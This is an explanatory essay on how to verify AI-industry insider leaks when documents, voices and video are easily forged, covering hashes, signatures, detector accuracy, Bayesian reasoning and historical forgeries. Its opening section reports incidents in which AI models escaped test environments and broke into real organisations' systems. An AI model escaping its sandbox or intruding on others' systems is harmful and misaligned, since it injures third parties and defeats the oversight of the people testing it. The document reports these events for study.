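# Verifying insider testimony about AI development when documents and recordings are easily forged

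## What do insiders reveal about AI development, and what has to be verified?

People who work at AI companies sometimes tell outsiders about test results, accidents or training methods that their employers have kept private. Verifying such testimony means judging how far to believe it without being able to look inside the company. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or outside evaluator with non-public knowledge of an AI developer's work. A disclosure is information an insider gives to a regulator, a court, a journalist or the public, with or without documents. Editors and judges have long experience of leaked papers and unnamed sources, but generative AI now lets anyone forge a plausible memo, chat log or voice recording in minutes.

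Most of what the world knows about AI developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, who release it by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. Employees fill the gaps only in exceptional circumstances, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Voluntary disclosure has recently declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, and the average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, which revised its indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But OpenAI's score also fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Property rights in algorithms also help companies shield them from scrutiny, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019),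 which proposed protecting whistleblowers to counter this.

### What outsiders cannot see for themselves

Internal evaluations are tests a developer runs on its own models, for instance to learn whether a model will help with a dangerous request or deceive its operators. Companies publish many of the results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Most outside testers have worked through an API, the interface through which customers' software queries a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that these testers have not seen the systems on which the company uses its models internally.

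*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Company spokespeople responded by describing their safety measures. The public cannot use these models, even through an interface, so readers cannot rerun the tests to check either account.

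Safety incidents can go unnoticed even by their victims. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found six runs in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The earliest break-ins dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. An employee who had come across those transcripts in May would have known about break-ins that neither the public nor the victims were aware of.

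Even an accurate count of incidents can be a poor measure of how much danger anyone was in. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. The total included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will record many incidents even at a low failure rate.

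Training practices are harder still to observe, because customers cannot tell from the finished product how the company made it. Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing power are among the subjects companies disclose least, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) listed other information outsiders would need, such as what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and how long models work without human steering. They found no standard procedure for reporting any of it. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but does not specify which facts about that use a company must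 give.

Insiders tend to know what they are talking about, at least in famous cases. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent were employees of the organisation at fault, and at least 90 percent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. However, Beri and Baker drew their sample from lists of notable cases, and it includes only whistleblowers who eventually succeeded, often after several unsuccessful reports. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often insiders who raise an alarm in good faith turn out to be wrong.

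### The forms the evidence takes

Formal reports are the easiest evidence for an outsider to read because someone has already gathered the results and drawn a conclusion. They are also edited, and several versions may exist. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports from February 2026, it used a version with five passages that were not in the public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists an internal review of the report, some internal monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey among the evidence METR received.

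Chat messages show what staff thought at the time, before anyone had a reason to tidy it up, but a joke or shorthand phrase can mislead a reader who was not part of the conversation. System logs, which software writes as events happen, are the most direct record, but they are bulky, technical and often stored as plain text that anyone with a copy can edit. Recordings preserve exact words and tone, but software can now imitate a speaker's voice.

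Many disclosures involve no file. Both articles by Mills, for example, rest largely on what people told a reporter. A spoken account leaves no file to forge or examine, so its weight depends on who is speaking, how that person learned the information, and whether others with independent knowledge agree.

Outside evaluators are unusual insiders because they often publish under their own names but on the company's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger assessment a few weeks later, records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence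 the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore had to take much of the basis for METR's conclusions on trust.

### Four questions that people run together

When a leak appears, people tend to ask whether it is "real". The word covers four separate matters.

Verifying that a source is an insider means checking the person's job and access. Someone in a company's sales department is an insider in the ordinary sense but may know nothing first-hand about a safety test. Verification is sometimes impossible. Beri and Baker could not determine whether the person behind the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of records about offshore companies, had worked inside the firm concerned. Establishing that someone is an insider can also harm them, since between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation.

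Authenticating an item means showing that it is what its bearer says it is. For a company memo, that means showing that the company's staff wrote it on or about the stated date and that its wording has not been altered. Authentication does not show that the contents are true.

Verifiers need to check that a document is complete and in context, because a selective one can mislead without containing a false sentence. In August 2026 the public received a redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), while METR read a private one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared how the two versions described AI's effect on the speed of the company's research. In the public text, Anthropic wrote that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private text, the central estimate was also just under two, and the company thought it more likely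 too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. Both texts were genuine, but a reader of the public one would have been more certain than the company was that the factor was below two.

Whether the content is true is usually the hardest question, and full access does not guarantee an answer. METR saw extensive private data at Anthropic but still reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to combine it. Progress generally requires corroboration from evidence that does not depend on the original source.

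The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose a man offers a newspaper a memo about a company's chatbot. He found it on a second-hand laptop and has never worked in the industry, so he is not an insider. The memo is genuine and nobody has altered the file, but it is missing one of its two attachments. It is also wrong, because its writer misread a column of figures and reported 30 dangerous answers in 100 tests when there had been 3. An inauthentic document can also have true contents, for example if an honest employee who has lost access to the original retypes it accurately from memory.

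### A hypothetical evaluation report

Methods of verification can be compared by applying them to the same imaginary case. An AI company has a rule against releasing any model that complies with more than 5% of the harmful requests in a certain test. Two weeks before a release, the company's evaluation team writes a three-page report saying that the model complied with 12% and so exceeded the limit. The team emails the report as a PDF to a few dozen colleagues. The company releases the model on schedule without mentioning the result. One of the recipients decides to disclose the report.

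All four questions arise at once. The person offering the PDF may or may not have been on the mailing list. Someone may have changed a 2 to a 12, or invented all three pages. The figure may also be missing context if the team tested the model before engineers added safeguards and a second test a week later gave a figure of 2. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a result from either stage alone is misleading. Finally, the figure of 12 may be wrong because the grading software had a fault.

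Even if the report passes on every count, it supports a narrower claim than many readers will take from it, because a failed threshold does not by itself make a released model dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

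### The records that accompany a file

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since. For the evaluation report, it would run from the team's first draft through the email to the journalist's copy. Chain of custody is the part of that record that documents who held the item, when, and in what state. If the employee photographed the pages at home and sent the pictures to a friend, who passed them to a reporter, the chain has three holders, each of whom had a chance to alter something.

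Metadata is information that software stores with a file, such as the author's name, the creation time and the program used. It can identify the source. It can also expose a careless forger whose memo dated March has a creation date in June, but it offers little protection against a careful one because anyone can edit the fields or set a computer's clock back before saving.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a change to any part of the file gives a different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the length of the input. Editing one word of a familiar typing exercise has this effect:

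| Text | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3bf76b692 |

A journalist who computes the hash of the evaluation report on the day it arrives can later show that nobody in the newsroom has changed it. The hash can't show whether the report was altered before it arrived, unless someone made a trustworthy record of the original's hash at the time. A different hash also doesn't show that the content has changed, because saving the PDF again with no visible change will normally alter the hash as thoroughly as rewriting the conclusion.

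A digital signature links a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two matching keys, one secret and one public. Software computes the file's hash and uses the secret key to turn it into a code, which is attached to the file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the code matches both the key and the file. If the company had signed the evaluation report, changing a 2 to a 12 would make the check fail. Even if the check succeeds, an investigator still has to establish that the public key belongs to the company and that no thief used the secret key. The signature also doesn't show that the report is correct, since a company can sign a mistaken report.

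### Who has to be convinced

Insiders often report first to someone in their own organisation. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied did so, though more than 80 percent had reported externally by their last disclosure. A manager at the AI company could check the evaluation report against the original and the test logs in minutes, but may also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about the result.

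If a statute allows it, a regulator can often demand the same records and question the people who wrote them. A specific and credible tip can justify opening an inquiry, but the regulator needs proof that will survive an appeal before it imposes a fine.

Courts can order a company to produce documents and can hear witnesses under oath, and the other side can challenge them. In the United States, a judge will generally let a jury see a document if there is enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. Meeting this low standard only allows the jury to consider the document. To win a civil case, a party must usually show that its claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

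Journalists cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, but they can meet the source, examine the file, look for a second person who saw the report, and ask the company about its contents. They need enough confidence in the story to publish it under the outlet's name and, if necessary, defend it in a libel suit. Some cautiously report what a source alleges even when they cannot vouch for the allegation.

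The public can check the least. A reader who sees a photograph of the report's second page on social media has no original to compare it with and no way to question the sender. Unless someone has published a signature or hash with the file, the reader can judge only how plausible the page looks and how far to trust whoever posted it.

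## How much is a document or recording worth as evidence once anyone can forge it?

A document or recording is good evidence for a leaker's story if an honest insider could easily supply it and a liar could not. Long technical papers and recordings of known voices used to meet that condition fairly well, because forging one took skill and days of work. A hoax from January 2026 shows how much weaker this evidence becomes when forgery takes minutes.

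### The food-delivery hoax

In the first days of 2026, a new Reddit account named Trowaway_whistleblow posted what looked like a confession by a software engineer at a large, unnamed food-delivery company. According to the post, the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and it gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted every badly paid order would get a high score, and the software would then stop offering them well-paid ones.

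The post drew more than 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*. DoorDash's chief executive and the head of Uber Eats both denied that it was about their companies. Jones (2026) noted in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had lent the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the hoax. The story was easy to believe because delivery companies had a real record of mistreating drivers.

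In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, technology reporter Casey Newton describes pursuing the scoop. Newton messaged the account, and nine minutes later the supposed engineer replied on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The man would not give his name and complained that other news organisations had wanted more personal information than he was willing to risk sharing. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the man sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred.

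The next morning he sent an 18-page paper titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It was dated October 2024 and had the name of an Uber research group and the word "Confidential" on every page. Among its charts and formulas, Newton found support for every claim in the Reddit post, including those unrelated to the scoring system, such as methods of evading regulators. A section near the end proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying or arguments and adjusting their pay offers accordingly. Newton admits the paper was convincing at first. It looked like many other AI papers, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

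Newton's doubts came mostly from the conversation. The man pressed for a publication date and made spelling mistakes that were not in the original post. He also said, truthfully, that other reporters had the paper. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes another journalist who had dealt with him and knew of the document. When Newton asked for current or former colleagues who could help explain the document, the man answered "Not really".

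Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can check for the invisible watermark that Google's image generators leave in their pictures. Gemini's output was "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI". Newton asked for the man's name and LinkedIn profile. The man said goodbye and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company read the paper for Newton and found various mistakes. The engineer explained that such companies run experiments and write up the results in narrow documents, and don't write down plans for exploiting people and evading the law. Uber also said that Uber Eats badges do not exist, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*.

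A more careful hoaxer would have passed several of these checks. He could have made the badge with software that leaves no watermark, copied the design of a real Uber badge and asked a chatbot for a duller paper. He would have had more trouble producing colleagues with employment histories who would answer a reporter's calls.

### Effort as evidence

For most of Newton's career, such a paper would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. Few people would do that much work to fool a reporter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. It uses odds, so a 20 percent chance that a source is genuine becomes 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

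odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 100 strangers bring a newspaper serious allegations about their employers, and 20 of them are genuine insiders. Half of the insiders can supply a long internal paper. Forging one takes a lot of work, so only one hoaxer in 100 does it. An insider is then 50 times more likely than a hoaxer to supply a paper, so receiving one raises the odds that the source is genuine from 0.25 to 12.5, a probability of about 93 percent. If a chatbot can write the paper and half of the hoaxers send one too, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the probability stays at 20 percent however impressive the paper looks.

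Easier forgery also lowers the probability a reporter should assign to a source being honest before examining the evidence. If a newspaper has 100 correspondents, 20 of them honest insiders, and 900 more hoaxers write in, the honest share falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. The illustrative figures below show how the two effects combine.

| Likelihood ratio of the document | Starting from 20% | Starting from 2% |
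|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 51% |
| 10 | 71% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |

If a source is unlikely enough to be genuine at the outset, even a document that is still hard to forge only brings the odds to roughly even. Insiders are as honest as before, but far more impostors now compete with them for reporters' attention. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now bog reporters down with evidence credible enough to need checking, on a scale that was not possible before.

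A ratio of exactly 1 is an extreme case that applies when a document contains no details an outsider could get wrong, but the delivery paper contained many. To forge the hypothetical evaluation report described earlier, a hoaxer would have to guess the team's name for its test, the model version it was testing that week and the layout of its results. A colleague of the team might spot a wrong guess at once, but a general reporter probably would not. The material that AI companies publish about their tests also helps a forger guess well.

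### How well people recognise fakes

How a recording or document looks or sounds could still be some evidence of its authenticity if people could tell real material from synthetic. Researchers have measured this most often with speech. In an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people listened to single clips and labelled each one real or fake. About half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 speech generators. Players caught 71.2 percent of the fakes, close to the 72.9 percent in a similar game in 2021. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to catch, at 61.3 percent. Players recognised only 64.1 percent of the real clips, down from 72.7 percent in the earlier game. Müller and Choong infer that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech, but the two games used different clips, so suspicion may not explain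 the whole drop.

A forger who wants to incriminate a particular executive needs a clone of that person's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. Listeners who did not know that some clips were synthetic judged a real speaker and that speaker's clone to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. A separate group, asked whether single clips were real or AI-generated, recognised 60.8 percent of the clones.

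Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found even weaker performance. Their 172 participants, all aged 18 to 30, heard each clip once and correctly classified 54.0 percent of the voices, compared with 65.5 percent of the photographs of faces. Participants who did well on one task did not reliably do well on the other, and their confidence did not indicate which voices they had judged correctly. None of these experiments used voices that the listeners knew personally. Someone who knows the speaker well may be harder to fool, according to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, so a reporter with a leaked recording has reason to play it to one of the speaker's former colleagues.

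Results for video are similar. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults watched silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with AI tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. They correctly judged whether a clip was real 62.5 percent of the time. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45 percent right, worse than guessing, yet rated their certainty at 62 percent on average. In a smaller test, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers recognised 79 percent of the AI clips animated from a still image but only 43 percent of those generated from a written prompt.

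These error rates imply likelihood ratios. The last column of the table shows the probability that an item is genuine after an average participant judges it real, assuming the probability was 20 percent beforehand.

| Study | Material | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Synthetic speech | 71.2% | 64.1% | 36% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 30% |
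| Xue and colleagues | Silent video | 61.5% | 63.5% | 29% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices | 51.4% | 56.5% | 23% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video from written prompts | 43% | 64% | 22% |

Forgery is even harder to see in a page of text. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three experienced loan reviewers to examine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. Every file was a forgery made by AI agents, which had replaced the names, addresses and account numbers in a genuine PDF but left the layout and the sums of money unchanged. The reviewers knew to report doubts about authenticity, but nobody had told them that the files were altered.

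Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 14 cited a real sign of forgery. All 14 relied on mismatched identifying numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. No one found an edit by its appearance, and some visual features that reviewers thought suspicious were also in the genuine originals. The sample is tiny, it included no genuine files for comparison, and the research came from Scam.ai, a detection company. Still, the result suggests looking for inconsistencies within a document. A forger who changes 2% to 12% in the evaluation report can make the new digits look perfect, but must also change the number of failures, the chart and any sentence that compares the result with the 5% limit.

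### How well software recognises them

Detection software can do much better than people under good conditions. Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the game, and it was right 94.5 percent of the time. If that rate held equally for real and fake clips, a pass from the detector would raise a 20 percent estimate that a clip is real to about 81 percent. But the detector's accuracy fell to 83.7 percent on speech from generators that work like large language models, which are among the most widely used.

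Detectors learn from past fakes, and many fail on newer ones. Nine of 11 downloadable audio detectors scored between 48 and 63 percent on a recent test in which guessing would give about 50, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). One of the 11 labelled every clip as fake. Most open-source detectors had been trained on synthetic speech from 2018 or earlier. Neural Defend sells a competing product, so it has an interest in making free tools look bad, but independent evidence also shows that detectors do poorly on newer fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had encountered online. The AUC of open-source detectors, a measure of how well they rank fakes above real items, fell by about half from older tests. Commercial tools did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. None reached 90 percent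 accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which comes from a team that also builds a detection system.

Detectors have a worse record on leaked documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on pictures of documents such as receipts and invoices, half of them genuine. The best averaged 70.2 percent. On pages from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, eight of the nine scored between 47 and 52 percent. The researchers also tested edits to documents that had been digital from the start, as most company memos are, and no detector scored above 51.1 percent. A detector they trained on documents averaged 85.3 percent but still did no better than guessing on some of those edits. A forger can also type a false memo in a word processor, which leaves none of the traces these tools detect.

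Text detectors examine the wording instead. According to Slashdot, when The Verge ran the delivery post through eight tools, five classified it as likely AI-generated, two classified it as human-written and one gave an inconclusive result. The best commercial products make far fewer errors than the free ones. But even a perfect detector would not settle whether a leak is authentic, because employees use chatbots to draft genuine memos and an honest source may use one to disguise a recognisable style.

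### What a watermark check can establish

Detectors have to infer how someone made a file, whereas a watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in its output so that matching software can find it later. SynthID, the system that exposed the badge, alters an image too slightly for people to notice. The watermark survives cropping, resizing and other common changes fairly well, according to the newsletter Indicator. Google's text version uses a secret key to slightly shift the model's choice among words that would fit equally well. Software with the key can find the pattern in a long enough passage, though thorough rewriting removes it.

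The check works only if the company behind the generator has added a watermark and lets others test for it. SynthID is Google's own system, so Gemini's check cannot tell whether an image came from a model that does not use it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, can choose a version without a watermark or switch the watermarking off. A forger can also work by hand in an image editor, without using a generator.

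A clean result from a watermark check is weak evidence that a badge is genuine. Suppose that 30 percent of forgers use a generator whose watermark the reporter can detect. Every genuine badge passes the check, and so do 70 percent of the forged ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.4, so a clean result raises a 20 percent probability that the badge is genuine to only 26 percent.

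A positive result is much more informative, but it doesn't prove that an image is fabricated. Gemini's message covered images edited with Google's AI as well as images generated by it. A real employee who used such a tool to blur the name on a real badge might have received a similar warning, and someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could run it through the tool. Newton already had other reasons for doubt, and the man's reaction added to them. Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, instead help honest people mark what is real.

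### Were recordings ever proof by themselves?

Philosophers disagree about how much is lost when recordings become easy to fake. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support testimony, the source of most of what people know about public life, in two ways. A recording can correct a false account afterward, and the possibility that one exists gives people a reason to be truthful and careful in the first place. Rini worries that deepfakes weaken both effects, which would also harm testimony about events that nobody recorded. A manager who tells staff in a meeting to bury a failed safety test has less reason to fear being secretly recorded if listeners assume that any recording could be synthetic.

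Don Fallis argues more formally in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that a signal carries information about an event when the signal is more likely if the event happened than if it did not. The likelihood ratio compares the same two probabilities. Deepfakes make it more likely that a video will show something that never took place, so even a genuine video carries less information. The size of the loss depends on how common convincing fakes are and how well the viewer can detect them, so a forensic analyst may still learn a good deal from a recording when an ordinary viewer would learn very little.

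Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that this view credits the camera with too much of a recording's trustworthiness. People have manipulated photographs since the nineteenth century. Recordings were trustworthy to the extent that photographers, editors and archivists followed norms about making and sharing them, and that others caught and punished those who broke the norms. On this account, deepfakes are a familiar kind of social problem, and Habgood-Coote thinks proposed remedies have focused too much on technology.

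Much of the dispute is about why a false recording used to be unlikely. Rini and Fallis stress that it was difficult to make one, while Habgood-Coote stresses the practices that discouraged people from trying. The delivery hoax gives some support to each side. The remark about the effort behind an 18-page paper shows that Newton had relied on the difficulty of forgery, and that protection is gone. But a reporter's ordinary questions about names and colleagues raised suspicion before any software did, and an engineer who knew how companies write explained what was wrong with the paper.

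Habgood-Coote's reply is more reassuring about professionals than about strangers, because a press photographer who fakes a picture can lose a career. The man behind Trowaway_whistleblow lost only a Signal account. Newton tried to give him more to lose by asking for his name and a LinkedIn profile. But a genuine engineer might also have refused, for fear of retaliation, so a refusal to be identified is only modest evidence of a hoax.

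## How were forged leaks exposed in the past?

The food-delivery hoax was exposed within days. Some older forgeries lasted far longer, even though they were made by hand and their victims included intelligence officers and senior editors.

### The letter without an original

In the 1920s there was a busy trade in fake Soviet documents. According to The Spectator's *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist* (2018), the Soviet regime sponsored some of them, and fraudsters sold others to whichever intelligence service or newspaper would pay. One letter, dated 15 September 1924, carried the name of Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, which promoted revolution abroad. According to The Spectator, the writer urged British communists to stir up insurrection in the armed forces and among munitions workers, and to support a trade treaty with the Soviet Union and a large loan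 to it. Both the treaty and the loan were controversial for Britain's first Labour government.

The Riga station of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service telegraphed the Zinoviev letter to London in what purported to be an English translation. Heffer, in *From Riga with Love*, points out that Zinoviev had written real letters to European communist parties, so another one was plausible. Although London had no signed Russian original to examine, the Foreign Office sent the Soviet government a protest, and the Daily Mail published the letter four days before the general election of 29 October 1924.

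Zinoviev's denial reached Britain's Trades Union Congress the next day. In the telegram, described in the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*, he called the letter a crude forgery and an "election manoeuvre". He would have had good reason to deny a genuine letter too, so his denial was weak evidence of forgery. Seventy-five years later, Gill Bennett, the Foreign Office's chief historian, completed the official history, *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*. Bennett followed the trail through London and Riga and judged the letter very probably a forgery, but could not establish for certain who wrote it.

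The letter probably did not cause Labour's election defeat. The party had already lost a confidence vote and the support of the Liberals, and its vote rose by a million, according to Baron's *Zinoviev Letter*. The suspicion that British officials had plotted against Labour persisted long afterwards, partly because nobody could rule it out.

### Errors of fact

In April 1982 two journalists from the West German magazine Stern showed the country's federal archive some loose pages that seemed to be in Adolf Hitler's handwriting, but did not mention any diaries. Josef Henke, the archivist responsible for Nazi party records, recalls in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that the pages gave no clue to which office or file they had come from, so he recommended handwriting and laboratory tests. State police compared four documents with genuine examples from the archive and concluded in May that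 the writing seemed to be Hitler's. An American expert and a Swiss expert agreed.

The laboratory work took longer. In March 1983 a federal police expert warned that at least one page might contain a paper whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime, but wanted to consult a paper chemist before deciding. On 22 April, without waiting for a conclusion, Stern announced that it had found Hitler's diaries, some 60 volumes for which it had paid 9.3 million marks (more than $4 million), according to German History in Documents and Images' *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries*.

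Stern let Henke choose three complete volumes only after this. He and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, examined them separately so that neither would influence the other. They found that a newspaper reader of the time would have known almost everything in them. They also found mistakes, such as a reference to a law that never existed and a ministerial title that came into official use almost four months after the entry's date.

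Four more volumes showed where the forger had found his material. He had taken much of it from the Nazi party newspaper and a post-war collection of Hitler's speeches, repeating their mistakes and adding his own. For example, in 1937 Hitler had congratulated Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of Epp's joining the army. The diary had Epp congratulating Hitler on that anniversary instead, which would mean Hitler had enlisted two years before he was born.

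Laboratory tests also showed that the paper, binding and ink did not come from the 1930s or early 1940s. The archive announced its findings on 6 May, two weeks after Stern's announcement. The Press' *Diaries 'forgeries'* (1983) reported that Stern had by then begun publishing the diaries and that extracts had appeared in The Sunday Times. A court later sentenced the forger, Konrad Kujau, and Stern's reporter, Gerd Heidemann, each to more than four and a half years in prison.

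Henke thought any historian of the period could have exposed the diaries, but Stern's reporters and businessmen had excluded the magazine's own historians. Stern had first tested the handwriting, which was the most skilful part of the forgery.

Errors of fact also exposed a set of forged papers about Niger's supposed sale of uranium to Iraq. UN weapons inspectors had been away from Iraq for years, and the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* describes the resulting concern that the country was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which the papers fitted. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a foreign government supplied them to the United States. In February 2003 the US government passed them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, and said it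 had doubts about them.

Voice of America reported that the agency compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic. Unnamed sources described some of the flaws to CNN (2003). A letter supposedly from Niger's president had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not his. Another, dated October 2000, was on the letterhead of a 1980s military government and had the signature of a man who had last been foreign minister 14 years earlier.

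The inspectors needed only weeks to identify the forgeries, but the uranium claim had already been public for months. CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, traced it to a US State Department statement of December 2002. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) described the papers as key evidence linking Iraq to a nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke. How much the forgeries contributed to the invasion is disputed, and the British government maintained that its own claim about African uranium rested on other intelligence.

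### A typeface and a false account of custody

On 8 September 2004, two months before a US presidential election, CBS broadcast a report about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. It showed four memos supposedly written by Jerry Killian, one of Bush's commanders, who had since died. The memos suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination and that his family's friends had tried to soften an inquiry. Other evidence already showed that Bush had missed the examination and months of drills. According to CBS News' *A Look Back At The Controversy*, the network also believed that credible sources supported the memos' contents.

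Critics on the internet soon objected that the memos looked as if they had been written on a modern computer. An independent panel that CBS appointed later heard the technical argument from Peter Tytell, a document examiner. According to *Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues*, an appendix to the panel's report, he began with a small raised "th" after a number in the memos. He knew of only one typewriter from the early 1970s that had a "th" key as standard, and it printed the letters underlined and no higher than the number.

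Tytell then looked at the spacing. Most typewriters of the period gave every letter the same width, but in the memos wide letters took up more room than narrow ones. The closest match was an expensive IBM machine used mostly by printers, and its capital M and W were much narrower than those in the memos. He concluded that the typeface was Times New Roman, which no typewriter offered at the time, and that someone had produced the memos on a computer.

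The panel found this reasoning persuasive but could not be certain that Tytell had considered every typeface then available. Copying had also blurred the memos, and he acknowledged that comparing the letters was partly subjective.

CBS defended its report for more than a week and refused to name its source, so outsiders could not trace who had held the memos. Then Bill Burkett, a former Guard officer, admitted that he had supplied them and had lied to CBS about how he obtained them. On 20 September, 12 days after the broadcast, CBS said it could no longer vouch for the memos. His admission removed the only account that connected them to Killian, though it did not prove they were forged.

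CBS ousted four executives after the panel reported, according to PBS NewsHour's *CBS ousts four executives over 60 Minutes controversy*. The memos also harmed the allegation they were meant to support, because people argued about typewriters and the network's motives instead of Bush's missed drills. An AI insider who adds a doubtful document to a true story runs the same risk.

### False items among genuine ones

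A forger who has stolen real files can place a few false items among many genuine ones, and the genuine ones make the false ones look credible. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, calls this a "tainted leak" and describes a case in detail.

In October 2016 the journalist David Satter, a critic of the Russian government, entered his password on a fake Google page. Intruders stole his email, and on 22 October CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, published several of his documents. Citizen Lab saw tampering in only one of them, Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

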